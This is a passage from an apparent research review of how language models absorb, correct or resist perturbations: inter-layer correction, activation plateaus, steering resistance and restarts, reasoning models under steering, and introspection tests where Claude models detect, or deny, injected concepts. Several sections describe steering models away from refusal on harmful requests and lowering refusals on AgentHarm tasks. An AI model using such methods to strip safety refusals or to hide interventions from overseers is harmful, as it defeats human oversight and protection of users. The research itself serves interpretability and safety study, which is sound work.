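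Attention and MLPs both contribute to the effect, but MLPs do more of the correcting. MLPs oppose the preceding MLP and attention outputs, while attention outputs oppose earlier MLPs and tend to reinforce other attention outputs. The number of corrections also varies by token. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, newlines averaged 12.4 corrections and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had high counts, and each additional 1,000 tokens of preceding text was associated with about one more correction per token.

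Patrawala and colleagues interpret these findings as "propose-and-reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next, which can draw on more context, removes the ones that don't fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove two of them. This would explain why the most corrected tokens tend to be those whose meaning depends on the surrounding text. But the researchers say they have not tested the hypothesis, and no experiment has yet identified the candidates or shown that the removed ones were wrong.

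They also considered a more mundane explanation. Because normalisation removes the length of the stream from each layer's input, a layer might write more than is needed for its output to have an effect, and the next layer might trim the excess. But trimming should shrink the whole contribution evenly, which is inconsistent with the eigenvalues. The effect also persists in Gemma 2, which normalises both what a layer reads and what it writes, and in OLMo 2, which normalises what a layer writes instead of what it reads.

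### When the correction appears in training

Pretraining produces this opposition between neighbouring layers. Patrawala and colleagues examined seven checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo 7B, an open model. They found no consistent opposition after 33,000 training steps (5% of the total). By step 135,500 (21% of training, or about half a trillion tokens), it had appeared in the middle of the network, and it then strengthened and spread to more layers. It developed the same way in two OLMo 2 models.

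The correction therefore can't originate in post-training, though post-training could still change its strength. Patrawala and colleagues also found the effect in instruction-tuned models, but they didn't measure whether it is stronger there than in the base versions.

The effect is absent in GPT-2, but researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2 small, so self-repair must be possible without systematic correction between neighbouring layers. The correction is also strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, whereas Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later ones. An explanation of self-repair therefore needn't explain the correction, or vice versa. For example, copy suppression accounts for part of the self-repair in GPT-2 but doesn't predict that each layer will partly reverse what the previous one did.

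Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be why GPT-2 and Phi lack the correction. Phi-3 is a useful comparison because its design closely follows Llama 2 but adds dropout after the attention and MLP parts. Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed dropout as the cause of self-repair, an effect that GPT-2 does have. Nobody has yet tested the newer suggestion by training otherwise identical models with and without dropout.

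### Activation plateaus

A different line of research leaves individual layers aside and asks how far one can move an activation before the output changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differ only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded the activation at that word after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other, and ran the first prompt again with a blend in place of A:

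A + t(B − A)

As t goes from 0 to 1, the activation moves in a straight line from A to B. Janiak and colleagues measured the distance between the final-layer activation in this run and in the original run. For this pair, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. If the model had responded evenly, moving a tenth of the way from A to B would have produced about a tenth of the full change. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus, and the paper calls the areas around A and B stable regions. When the two prompts meant nearly the same thing, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a fairly steady rate, which they took to mean that both activations lay in one region.

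They repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The jump was steeper in larger models, both among OLMo models (1 and 7 billion parameters) and among Qwen2 models (0.5 to 7 billion). It also grew steeper during pretraining. The curves were close to straight lines in randomly initialised OLMo models, and the plateaus formed during training, with the smaller model levelling off earlier. Plateaus are therefore a product of pretraining, like the correction between layers.

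Plateaus don't seem to depend on that correction, however. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT and Phi models, the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no correction. They also mention Gemma as an exception, which would make it a case of correction without plateaus. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B with a somewhat different method, so the exception may not hold.

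Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the source of the flatness in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus become flatter and the jump steeper as more layers separate the altered activation from the point of measurement. Shinkle and Heimersheim then repeated the interpolation with parts of the network frozen at their average outputs. Freezing the attention outputs made little difference, but freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus entirely. The plateaus also survived in a version of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without its normalisation layers, so normalisation isn't necessary for them, although the remaining layers may have learned to reproduce its effect.

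Freezing the MLPs disrupts the plateaus, which would not happen if later layers simply ignored the altered direction. The MLPs must therefore be changing their outputs in a way that keeps the result stable. Finlayson and colleagues would still call this passive, because the MLPs perform the same computation on every input and nothing in the network has to detect a disturbance first.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this stability is specific to activations that real text produces. It compared real activations in GPT-2 small with random points that had the same mean and covariance, and with artificial activations assembled from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The plateaus were flattest around the real activations. Finlayson and colleagues found a related difference in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models.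 Natural activations usually get somewhat longer from one layer to the next. Artificial ones with the same mean and covariance tend to get shorter at many layers, which requires a layer's output to point partly against the residual stream it receives. After further layers, the artificial activations grow at nearly the natural rate, which the researchers take as a sign that the model has moved them closer to natural activations.

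### Why a model might protect some directions more than others

One theory predicts that correction should be selective. Many researchers think language models represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap slightly. Suppose two features have directions with a cosine of 0.1, and the first is active with a strength of 10. A later component that measures along the second feature's direction will read 1, even if that feature is absent. With many active features, these false readings add up, and a model that computes with them would carry the errors forward.

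Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim start from the theoretical argument that a network can compute in superposition only if it removes interference while preserving real signals. The network should therefore respond more to a push along a feature than along an arbitrary direction. They call this feature-specific error correction.

In their main experiment, they rotate an activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measure how far the activation near the end of the network moves. They take the median over 30 short pieces of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest movement that the less responsive direction can produce, so that both can reach it.

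The key comparison is between a pure direction and a mixture of two. Write A₁ and A₂ for the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions and A for that of a mixture, where φ sets the proportions (0° is all of the first direction and 90° all of the second). The researchers fit the measured angles with

(sin A · cos φ / sin A₁)^p + (sin A · sin φ / sin A₂)^p = 1

We can use the exponent p to test whether the pure directions are special. If p = 2, the curve is an ellipse, and mixtures and pure directions need equally large pushes to leave the plateau, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. If p is greater than 2, mixtures need a larger push.

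As an example, suppose that the wealth direction and the gender direction each break the plateau at 30°, where the sine is 0.5. For an even mixture φ is 45°, and the equation reduces to

sin A = 0.5 × 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2, the mixture also breaks the plateau at 30°. As p becomes very large, the angle approaches 45°, because the model then responds only when the push along one of the two directions is large enough by itself. The 30° angles are invented, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this pair and obtained p = 2.40, which would put the mixture at 32°. The sine of the angle rises from 0.50 to 0.53, so the mixture needs a push about 6% larger than with p = 2.

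Across many pairs in Gemma-2-9B they found:

| Type of direction | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (difference of means) | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Directions optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 | 1.97 |

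The contrastive directions represent languages, programming languages and concepts such as gender and sentiment. Differences between randomly paired activations are the strictest control, because they differ from the contrastive directions only in lacking a common concept. The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models, at other layers and with other measures of the output. As the researchers rotated these directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

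An exponent p above 2 matters for theory because the response can then single out more than n directions in an n-dimensional space, as superposition requires. With p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic form, which has at most n nonzero eigenvalues and so can't single out more than n directions.

The measured preference is real but modest, since an exponent of 2.3 corresponds to a push only 5% larger for an even mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network whose features they knew, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. This makes their argument plausible, but the artificial network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so we can't use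 it to estimate how far off the directions in Gemma are.

The exponent also may not measure error correction. The researchers note that natural activations may lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, and that the model may return slightly perturbed activations to that surface without treating features as fixed directions. In preliminary work, they searched for directions with a high exponent p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. So a high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature, even if the theory is right.

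### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Language models can also cope with damage to their input text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLPs on clean number sequences and then replaced some of the numbers. With 30% of the numbers set to zero, the larger model still continued the sequence correctly 67% of the time. They also deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts for five instruction-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters.

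They traced the recovery by running the models on a damaged input and restoring the clean activations at selected positions. In the first layer of the small model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring intact positions had the larger effect, and near the final layer almost all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. The larger models showed the same shift at varying depths.

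Garg and Beck correctly conclude that this recovery arises without any training on damaged inputs, but the small models trained with a dropout rate of 10%, which exposed them to internal damage. More importantly, this recovery differs from self-repair because a damaged input still contains evidence of what is missing. If a sequence reads 2, 4, 0, 8, 10, the remaining numbers show the rule, and the model can continue it without any later layer offsetting an earlier one's error. A steering vector, by contrast, changes the result of the computation and leaves the text intact.

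Garg and Beck compared the true effect of corruption on the output with a straight-line prediction from the clean activation. Close to the clean activation, the prediction was good whether or not the model went on to recover. At the full displacement, its error was several times larger when the model failed to recover than when it recovered. This would fit with plateaus if the failed cases had crossed a boundary between stable regions, but Garg and Beck didn't test for such boundaries.

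Direct training also improved robustness a great deal, so ordinary pretraining had evidently left room for more. After fine-tuning on sequences with half of their numbers corrupted, the small model's accuracy fell to one half at 90% corruption instead of 40%, and it lost almost no accuracy on clean sequences. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on corrupted text gave less uniform gains.

### What correction means for steering

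A steering vector passes through the same layers as any other perturbation, but the measurements suggest that its direction affects how much of it survives. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiment on Gemma-2-9B, rotating activations towards wealth or gender moved the late activations further than rotating them by the same angle towards random directions, at every angle for at least 63% of the prompts. Giglemiani and colleagues had found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. When they moved one activation towards another real one, the output jumped after 41 steps on average, compared with 52 for a random target. Adding random noise is therefore a poor test of how strongly a model resists steering, because a model may absorb the noise and still respond to a vector of the same length that matches one of its features.

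Even good steering vectors often need surprisingly large coefficients. Patrawala and colleagues cite work on Claude 3 Sonnet in which effective steering took up to ten times a feature's highest normal value. They suggest that the next layer corrects the added vector, so the experimenter has to add more than that layer can correct. Their own measurements are compatible with this, because the next layer's opposition begins to weaken once they amplify a contribution beyond roughly two or three times its normal size. But they amplified a layer's own output and never added a steering vector. Outside researchers also can't check whether Claude 3 Sonnet has this correction mechanism, because its weights aren't public.

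Plateaus are another explanation, but they predict a different relationship between the size of the push and its effect. If a layer has an eigenvalue of −0.5 along the steering direction, a push of 4 leaves 2 and a push of 8 leaves 4, so even weak steering has a proportionate effect. If the activation sits on a plateau, a push of 4 may do almost nothing and a push of 8 may change the behaviour completely. Both effects could be present in the same model. Researchers could separate them by increasing the coefficient in small steps and recording how much of the vector remains after each layer.

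Finlayson and colleagues give some evidence for the second explanation. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that the activation landed in the middle of the neighbouring stable region, which they call a basin. On general web text, the model's top prediction was Chinese for 77.9% of tokens, compared with 74.8% at the best fixed strength and 58.6% with no tuning. The location of the basins therefore helps predict the strength needed, but a well-chosen fixed strength works nearly as well.

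The two accounts of what gets corrected are in some tension. If propose-and-reject is right, layers remove features that don't fit the context. Steering vectors are usually such features, since experimenters add them to introduce something the context lacks. Yet Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pushed activations towards wealth and gender in random excerpts of web text, where these were presumably irrelevant most of the time, and the model still responded more strongly than to random directions. Perhaps layers damp irrelevant features, but less than they damp noise. No experiment so far has added the same steering vector in contexts where it fits and contexts where it doesn't, and compared how much the next layer removes.

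Finlayson and colleagues also applied their method to refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They found two basins along the refusal direction, one for answers that comply and one for answers that refuse. In their example, the user asks why the sky is blue, and the researchers push the activations at only the first token position of the response into the refusal basin. The model refuses to answer, and the activations at the following tokens tend to stay in that basin without further steering.

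## Steering during generation: when a model returns to its task

A steered model sometimes breaks off partway through an off-topic answer and goes back to the question, even though the steering vector is still active. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance, and most of what we know about it comes from their experiments.

### The experiment

They asked five instruction-tuned models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. While a model was answering, they added the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature to its residual stream, at a single layer and for every token. To keep the feature unrelated to the question, they excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answer. Where the features had descriptions, they also dropped the more abstract half, because an irrelevant mention of Hawaiian tourism is easier to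 notice than a slightly more diplomatic tone. Many features that matter for safety, such as those for refusing or agreeing, are abstract, so the results may not carry over to them.

In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about how to calculate probability while being steered towards a feature for lists of body positions. The model first said that the method depends on whether one is standing or sitting. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound account of probability. The steering was still on, and the new answer contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a formula from optics.

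Weak steering hardly changes the answer, and very strong steering produces gibberish. The strength needed varies by feature, so the researchers tuned it separately for each one, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt. Without steering, the models averaged between 88 and 92.

Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each answer into attempts and scored each attempt on how well it addressed the question and avoided the steered topic. It started a new attempt only where the text included an explicit statement of starting over. Four other judge models regraded 1,000 of the answers. Judges agreed 90–96% of the time on whether an answer contained a restart, and all five found the most recoveries in Llama-3.3-70B.

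### Restarts and recoveries

The paper reports two rates:

multi-attempt rate = answers with a restart / all answers

recovery rate = answers whose last attempt scores higher than the first / all answers

Llama-3.3-70B gave 4,877 steered answers. About 361 of them (7.4%) contained a restart. In roughly half of those, about 185 (3.8% of all answers), the last attempt scored higher than the first. This count includes increases of any size, so the last attempt could still be a poor answer.

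The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, recovered in under 1% of answers and restarted in at most 1.2%. The smallest Gemma restarted only five times in 4,948 answers, too few to estimate how often its restarts succeed. With steering switched off, the judge found no restarts in 7,892 answers, so steering must cause them, either directly or through the text it produces.

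Llama-3.3-70B differs from the other models in more than size, so size may not explain the gap between them. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70B model at layer 33 of 80, which left 47 layers in which it could compensate, and Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 of 32, which left 13. They chose layer 33 partly because it gave clearer examples of recovery, and they acknowledge that this could bias the comparison. Steering depth probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because the largest Gemma rarely recovered when steered at a similar relative depth. For that model, too, they chose the layer that gave more recoveries.

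Recovery occurs only in a narrow range of steering strengths. In a separate test on Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers tried ten strengths, applying each one to every feature. Restarts peaked at 2.7% of answers and recoveries at 1.0%, both at strengths slightly below the calibrated average. Weaker steering left less to correct, and stronger steering made the answers degenerate into repetition. These rates are lower than in the main experiment because a strength that suits one feature is too high or too low for another. With about 226 answers per strength, the peaks represent only six restarts and two recoveries, so the exact strengths at which they occur are uncertain.

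The effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. McKenzie and colleagues also made steering vectors from the model's activations on the titles of random Wikipedia articles, and the recovery rate with these was 3.6% over 278 answers, almost the same as before.

### What triggers a restart

A restart could mean that the model has some internal means of detecting the vector. It could also mean that the off-topic text already in its input makes a correction likely, as it might if someone else had written that text. To separate these, McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of steered, off-topic answers and gave them to the same model as the start of its own answer, without steering:

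| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, off-topic beginning supplied | 7.0–13.5% | about 95% |
| Steering throughout, same questions | 2–3% | about 50% |

The range in the first row covers beginnings of 500 to 2,000 characters. The steered rate is lower than the earlier 7.4% because the test used only long off-topic beginnings, which excluded questions where the model had restarted early.

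Off-topic text is thus enough to trigger a restart, and the vector makes restarts rarer and less successful. A steered model might also use some internal sign of the vector, but we can't infer this from its restarts. Testing whether models can detect steering apart from its effect on their text requires different experiments, including some on models trained to report steering.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before answering, behave similarly when only the text is wrong. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the working of nine such models partway through by inserting false facts, faulty steps, random characters or unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, then let each model continue. In nearly every case, most continuations still reached the right answer on problems the models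 could normally solve. About 15% of sentences in unaltered working expressed doubt. This share jumped immediately after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences.

They also had one model continue another's altered reasoning. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written the earlier text, and in 99.3% when it had written the text itself. The smaller model recovered in only about two-thirds of cases, whichever model had written the text. A model that takes over partway through has no access to the activations that produced the earlier text, so it can only use the text itself to recover. The larger model also recovered much more often, which suggests that Llama-3.3-70B's restarts may reflect a general skill at correcting bad text and have little to do with steering.

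Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover. When von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after an early switch to an unrelated topic, the share of logic problems on which most continuations succeeded rose by 20.5 percentage points. For other alterations, the gain was mostly between zero and three points. Paraphrasing the model's working, which kept the content but removed many expressions of doubt, reduced accuracy more consistently than any other alteration.

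### Staying on topic after a restart

After a restart, the model's input contains some on-topic text, which could keep the rest of the answer on topic without any further resistance to the vector. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 recovered answers. For each one they also had the unsteered model write an on-topic passage as long as the text after the restart, and then let the steered model continue from it. A simpler judge scored only the relevance of the continuation:

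| Text scored | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with nothing supplied | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of a clean on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| Steered text after the model's own restart | 54.5 |

The clean passage raises the score by about 22 points, and the restart raises it by about 46. So on-topic text in general accounts for a little under half of the restart's improvement.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rest. An explicit correction may be better context than an ordinary on-topic passage, since it marks the earlier topic as a mistake. Restarting may also activate components that oppose steering, or the model may somehow use the vector itself to identify what to suppress. Only the last two would be active compensation that goes beyond responding to text.

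The comparison may also overstate the difference that needs explaining. The paper counts an answer as recovered only if its later attempt scored higher, so the last row includes only answers that improved, while the continuations of clean passages were included whether they turned out well or badly. Some of the 24-point difference would probably appear even if a restart were no more useful than any other on-topic text. To remove this bias, experimenters could rerun the steered model several times from just after each restart and score every continuation, including the failures.

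### Features that contribute to restarts

To look for the internal basis of restarts, McKenzie and colleagues paired Llama-3.3-70B's normal answers with the wrong questions and searched for features whose activity differed between correct and incorrect pairs. They found 26 and removed their contributions to the stream while steering the model as before. Restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while the average score of first attempts barely changed. When they instead removed random features with similar activity, restarts were 7.9% and recoveries 4.2%, so the reduction is specific to the 26 features.

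This is good evidence that the features contribute to restarts, but three-quarters of the restarts happen without them. The 26 features also don't look like a dedicated monitor. Only about half are clearly more active when the answer doesn't match the question, and their labels include formal acknowledgments sections. On 20 new questions, removing the 18 features that were more active for mismatched answers cut the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.3%. Removing the other eight cut it to 2.9%, which wouldn't be expected if the features simply detected off-topic text. With about 240 answers in each condition, these rates correspond to 12, 8 and 7 recoveries, too few for a firm conclusion.

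In answers with a successful restart, the 26 features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as they were in answers that went well from the start. Their activity began to change before the model wrote any correction. But the researchers had selected these features for responding differently to off-topic text, and the model had already written plenty of it by then. The early change therefore doesn't show that the features respond to the vector.

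### Prompts and training that increase restarts

McKenzie and colleagues made restarts much more common by adding a sentence to each question that told the model to stop and return to the subject whenever it noticed that it was drifting. With this instruction, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of answers, up from 7.4%, and recovered in 14.8%, up from 3.8%. First attempts scored about the same as before, so the instruction didn't protect them from steering. Just under half of the restarts helped, which was no better than without the instruction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same instruction raised the recovery rate only from 0.4% to 2.2%.

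Training had a larger effect on the 8B model. The researchers had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write answers that wander off topic, admit it and start again. An answer might discuss Roman aqueducts before explaining how to add fractions, for example. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of these examples and ordinary answers. They computed the training loss only on the correction and the text after it, so that the model would learn to recover without also learning to digress. They then recalibrated the steering strength for each fine-tuned model.

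The model restarted more often when the training mixture contained more correction examples, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. On their project page, McKenzie and colleagues report a highest recovery rate of 18.3% and say at one point that the training taught the model how to recover. The paper's measurements don't support that description, since the whole increase in recovery came from more frequent attempts. However, the model was not steered during training. A model trained to finish its corrections while still being steered might learn to make better ones.

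### How active the recovery is

This kind of recovery isn't passive robustness, because the model changes course after its answer has already gone wrong. But the experiments don't show any layer cancelling the steering vector. The corrected answer about probability still contained a trace of steering, and the model's ordinary ability to correct bad text can explain the restart. The best remaining evidence for anything beyond ordinary correction is the unexplained part of the improvement after a restart, and selection may explain some of that.

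*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it again at progressively later layers, using two other models and four word tasks. It found no evidence that the vector's early effect soon becomes a state that persists without the vector. Later layers apparently still depend on the vector, which they couldn't do if the layers in between had removed it.

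The main experiment can't detect silent recovery. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual, unannounced returns to the question, but it was unreliable. A human rater gave an average score of 3.3 to answers that the judge had scored at least 8 out of 10 for recovery. Some of these answers had never gone off topic. The true rate of recovery may therefore be higher than 3.8%, but nobody has a good estimate.

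All five models in the study had gone through post-training, so it can't establish whether post-training produced the behaviour. The fine-tuning experiment shows that further training can make restarts far more common in a model that rarely restarts, but not that this happened to Llama-3.3-70B. The behaviour could have come from pretraining, since people often correct themselves in writing. Von Recum and colleagues mention earlier work that traced when this kind of self-correction first appears during pretraining, which would mean that post-training isn't always necessary. A simple first comparison would be to give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same off-topic beginnings, because this doesn't require a steering vector that fits both.

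### Reasoning models under steering

Reasoning models often correct themselves even without steering, which might help them resist steering better than other models. The results vary, and one important factor seems to be whether the steering was on while the model wrote its reasoning.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They varied both the steering and the reasoning that came before the answer:

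| Reasoning before the answer | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Written without steering | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Written under steering | No | 48% |

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, reasoning that supported refusal made the answer harder to steer. They conclude that the reasoning actively counteracts steering, but the model wrote it before steering began, so it can't have been a response to the vector. When the model wrote its reasoning under steering, and so could respond to the vector, it complied with almost every request. This was quite unlike Llama-3.3-70B's behavior in the probability example.

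The kind of steering may explain the difference. A passage about body positions is obviously off topic in an answer about probability, but reasoning that leads towards answering a user's request stays on topic, so the model has less reason to restart. The evidence comes from only one model, though, and Yang and colleagues didn't systematically check what the steered reasoning contained.

Reasoning can also limit the side effects of steering without preventing its main effect. *TrustMI* (2026) steers how much an assistant trusts its user and tests the result on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents with matching harmless ones. In the reasoning condition, Qwen3.5-9B reasons without steering before it acts. Steering towards trust still made it refuse fewer harmful tasks and do better at them. Steering away from trust lowered its score on the harmless tasks by 5.0 points with reasoning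 and 14.6 points without it.

Liu and Sreedhar's *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* gives stronger evidence of resistance. They used questions that invite well-known errors of judgement, such as ignoring base rates, and looked for a direction that controls how often a model makes them. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along this direction moved the error rate between 31% and 69%. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which Yang and colleagues also used, the rate moved by at most 5 percentage points and followed no consistent trend, even though the activations still distinguished answers with these errors from answers without them.

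Liu and Sreedhar seem right to draw a narrow conclusion. They steered at a fixed scale and didn't calibrate it to the reasoning model. In some of their follow-up tests, the intervention hardly changed the model's predictions on the prompt, so it may have been too weak. We also can't tell whether the model corrected itself during its reasoning or was insensitive to the direction from the start. Yang and colleagues could steer the same model on refusal, so it isn't immune to steering in general.

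Steering can also affect self-correction directly. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds a direction related to confidence and steers along it after a model has proposed an answer. Steering towards confidence suppresses backtracking and makes the model slightly less likely to recover from a wrong answer, and steering the other way makes recovery slightly more likely. A model that has to doubt its own text in order to correct itself would be poorly protected against steering that raises its confidence.

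### Steering strength and model size

If larger models correct themselves more, steering might become less effective as models grow. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, reported such a decline. They steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models on multiple-choice questions, where one option refuses a harmful request and the other complies. For each model they took the layer with the largest effect and fitted

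y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline comes between the two smaller models, despite the fivefold increase in size from 13B to 70B. A curve with three adjustable constants can fit any three steadily flattening points, whatever the underlying law, so we shouldn't use this one to predict the effect in larger models.

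Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it. They didn't test this, and they list increasing the vector's strength in larger models as a next experiment. Some of the decline may therefore have occurred because the vector was smaller relative to the rest of the residual stream. McKenzie and colleagues cite the result as consistent with their own, but the two studies measure different things. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the strength until first attempts were about equally bad in every model, which removes the difference in sensitivity that Ali and colleagues measured. A large model could be as easy to steer off topic as a small one and still be more likely to return to its task.

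Other studies don't find a general decline. In the Pythia base models, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the average effect of steering grows about 3.4-fold between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, levelling off at the upper end. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) finds no detectable trend among Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, and a clear effect in all five larger models it tests, which go up to 72 billion. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steers a model's choice of tool. The steering works on every instruction-tuned model it tests with at least 4 billion parameters, and in the Gemma family it generally works better on instruction-tuned models than on base models. So post-training doesn't always make models harder to steer.

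Size may matter more for how well a model keeps functioning while steered. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), answers lost coherence much faster in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than in a 70-billion-parameter one as steering strength increased. This could make it easier for the larger model to recover, since a model has to be coherent to write a useful correction.

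But a small experiment in a 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, found that larger models had a narrower range of steering strengths that changed their answers without making them incoherent. The author tried to make Gemma 3 models call the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The smaller models gave this wrong answer at strengths that left their coding ability mostly intact, while the largest became incoherent before they gave it. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly across their layers, which would be passive robustness. A commenter objected that simply adding a vector may suit larger models' activations less well, in which case better steering methods could restore the effect.

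## Detection experiments: whether models notice a perturbation, and whether noticing helps

A steered model can return to its subject just by reading its own off-topic text, so its restarts don't show whether it detects the steering vector internally. Researchers have tested for this by asking models whether anyone has altered their activations. A model that detects the change might be able to use that information to resist it.

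### Injected concepts in Claude models

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. For each of 50 random words, he had made a difference-of-means vector by comparing activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" with activations on the same prompt about other words. In injection trials, he added one of these vectors to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the answer. In control trials, he added nothing.

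An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The report also had to come before any mention of the concept, so that the model couldn't infer the injection from its own text. In one answer, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence and then said it had detected something.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. It usually missed weaker injections, and stronger ones made it fixate on the concept or write gibberish. Sometimes it denied an injection that was plainly affecting its response. When injected with the vector for "ocean", it said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed".

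We can't interpret a 20% success rate without the false positive rate, which is how often the model reports an injection in control trials. A model that answers yes at random will sometimes name the right concept, because a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely. In 100 control trials, the production Claude models reported no injections, so Opus 4.1's reports depended on the vector. The base models Lindsey tested had fairly high false positive rates, and none had more successes than false positives. Some "helpful-only" models, which Anthropic post-trained to avoid refusing, also gave many false positives.

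The vector might also make a model say yes to anything. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and it didn't say yes more often. Smaller models can fail this control. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seemed to detect strong injections at its first layer with 97.3% accuracy. This was entirely a general shift towards yes, since the injections raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the question about injections and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

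The same model did much better on a task where a bias towards answering yes couldn't help. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It identified the correct sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only for injections in early layers. They suggest that later layers need time to combine the signal before the residual stream recovers from the perturbation. If so, the compensation described in earlier sections would remove the evidence a model needs to report a perturbation.

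### What the model detects

A model can detect an injection without knowing its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Neither model gave false positives in its 30 or 50 control trials, and Qwen3-235B reported up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer. It named the right concept much less often, and about three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", regardless of which vector was injected. At many layers, it also answered yes about as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where reports about the model itself were clearly more common.

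In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B frequently reported an injection in these trials as well. The models still couldn't distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection when "manipulated prompt" was a separate answer option. Their reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual, which Singh and colleagues argue is not enough for introspection.

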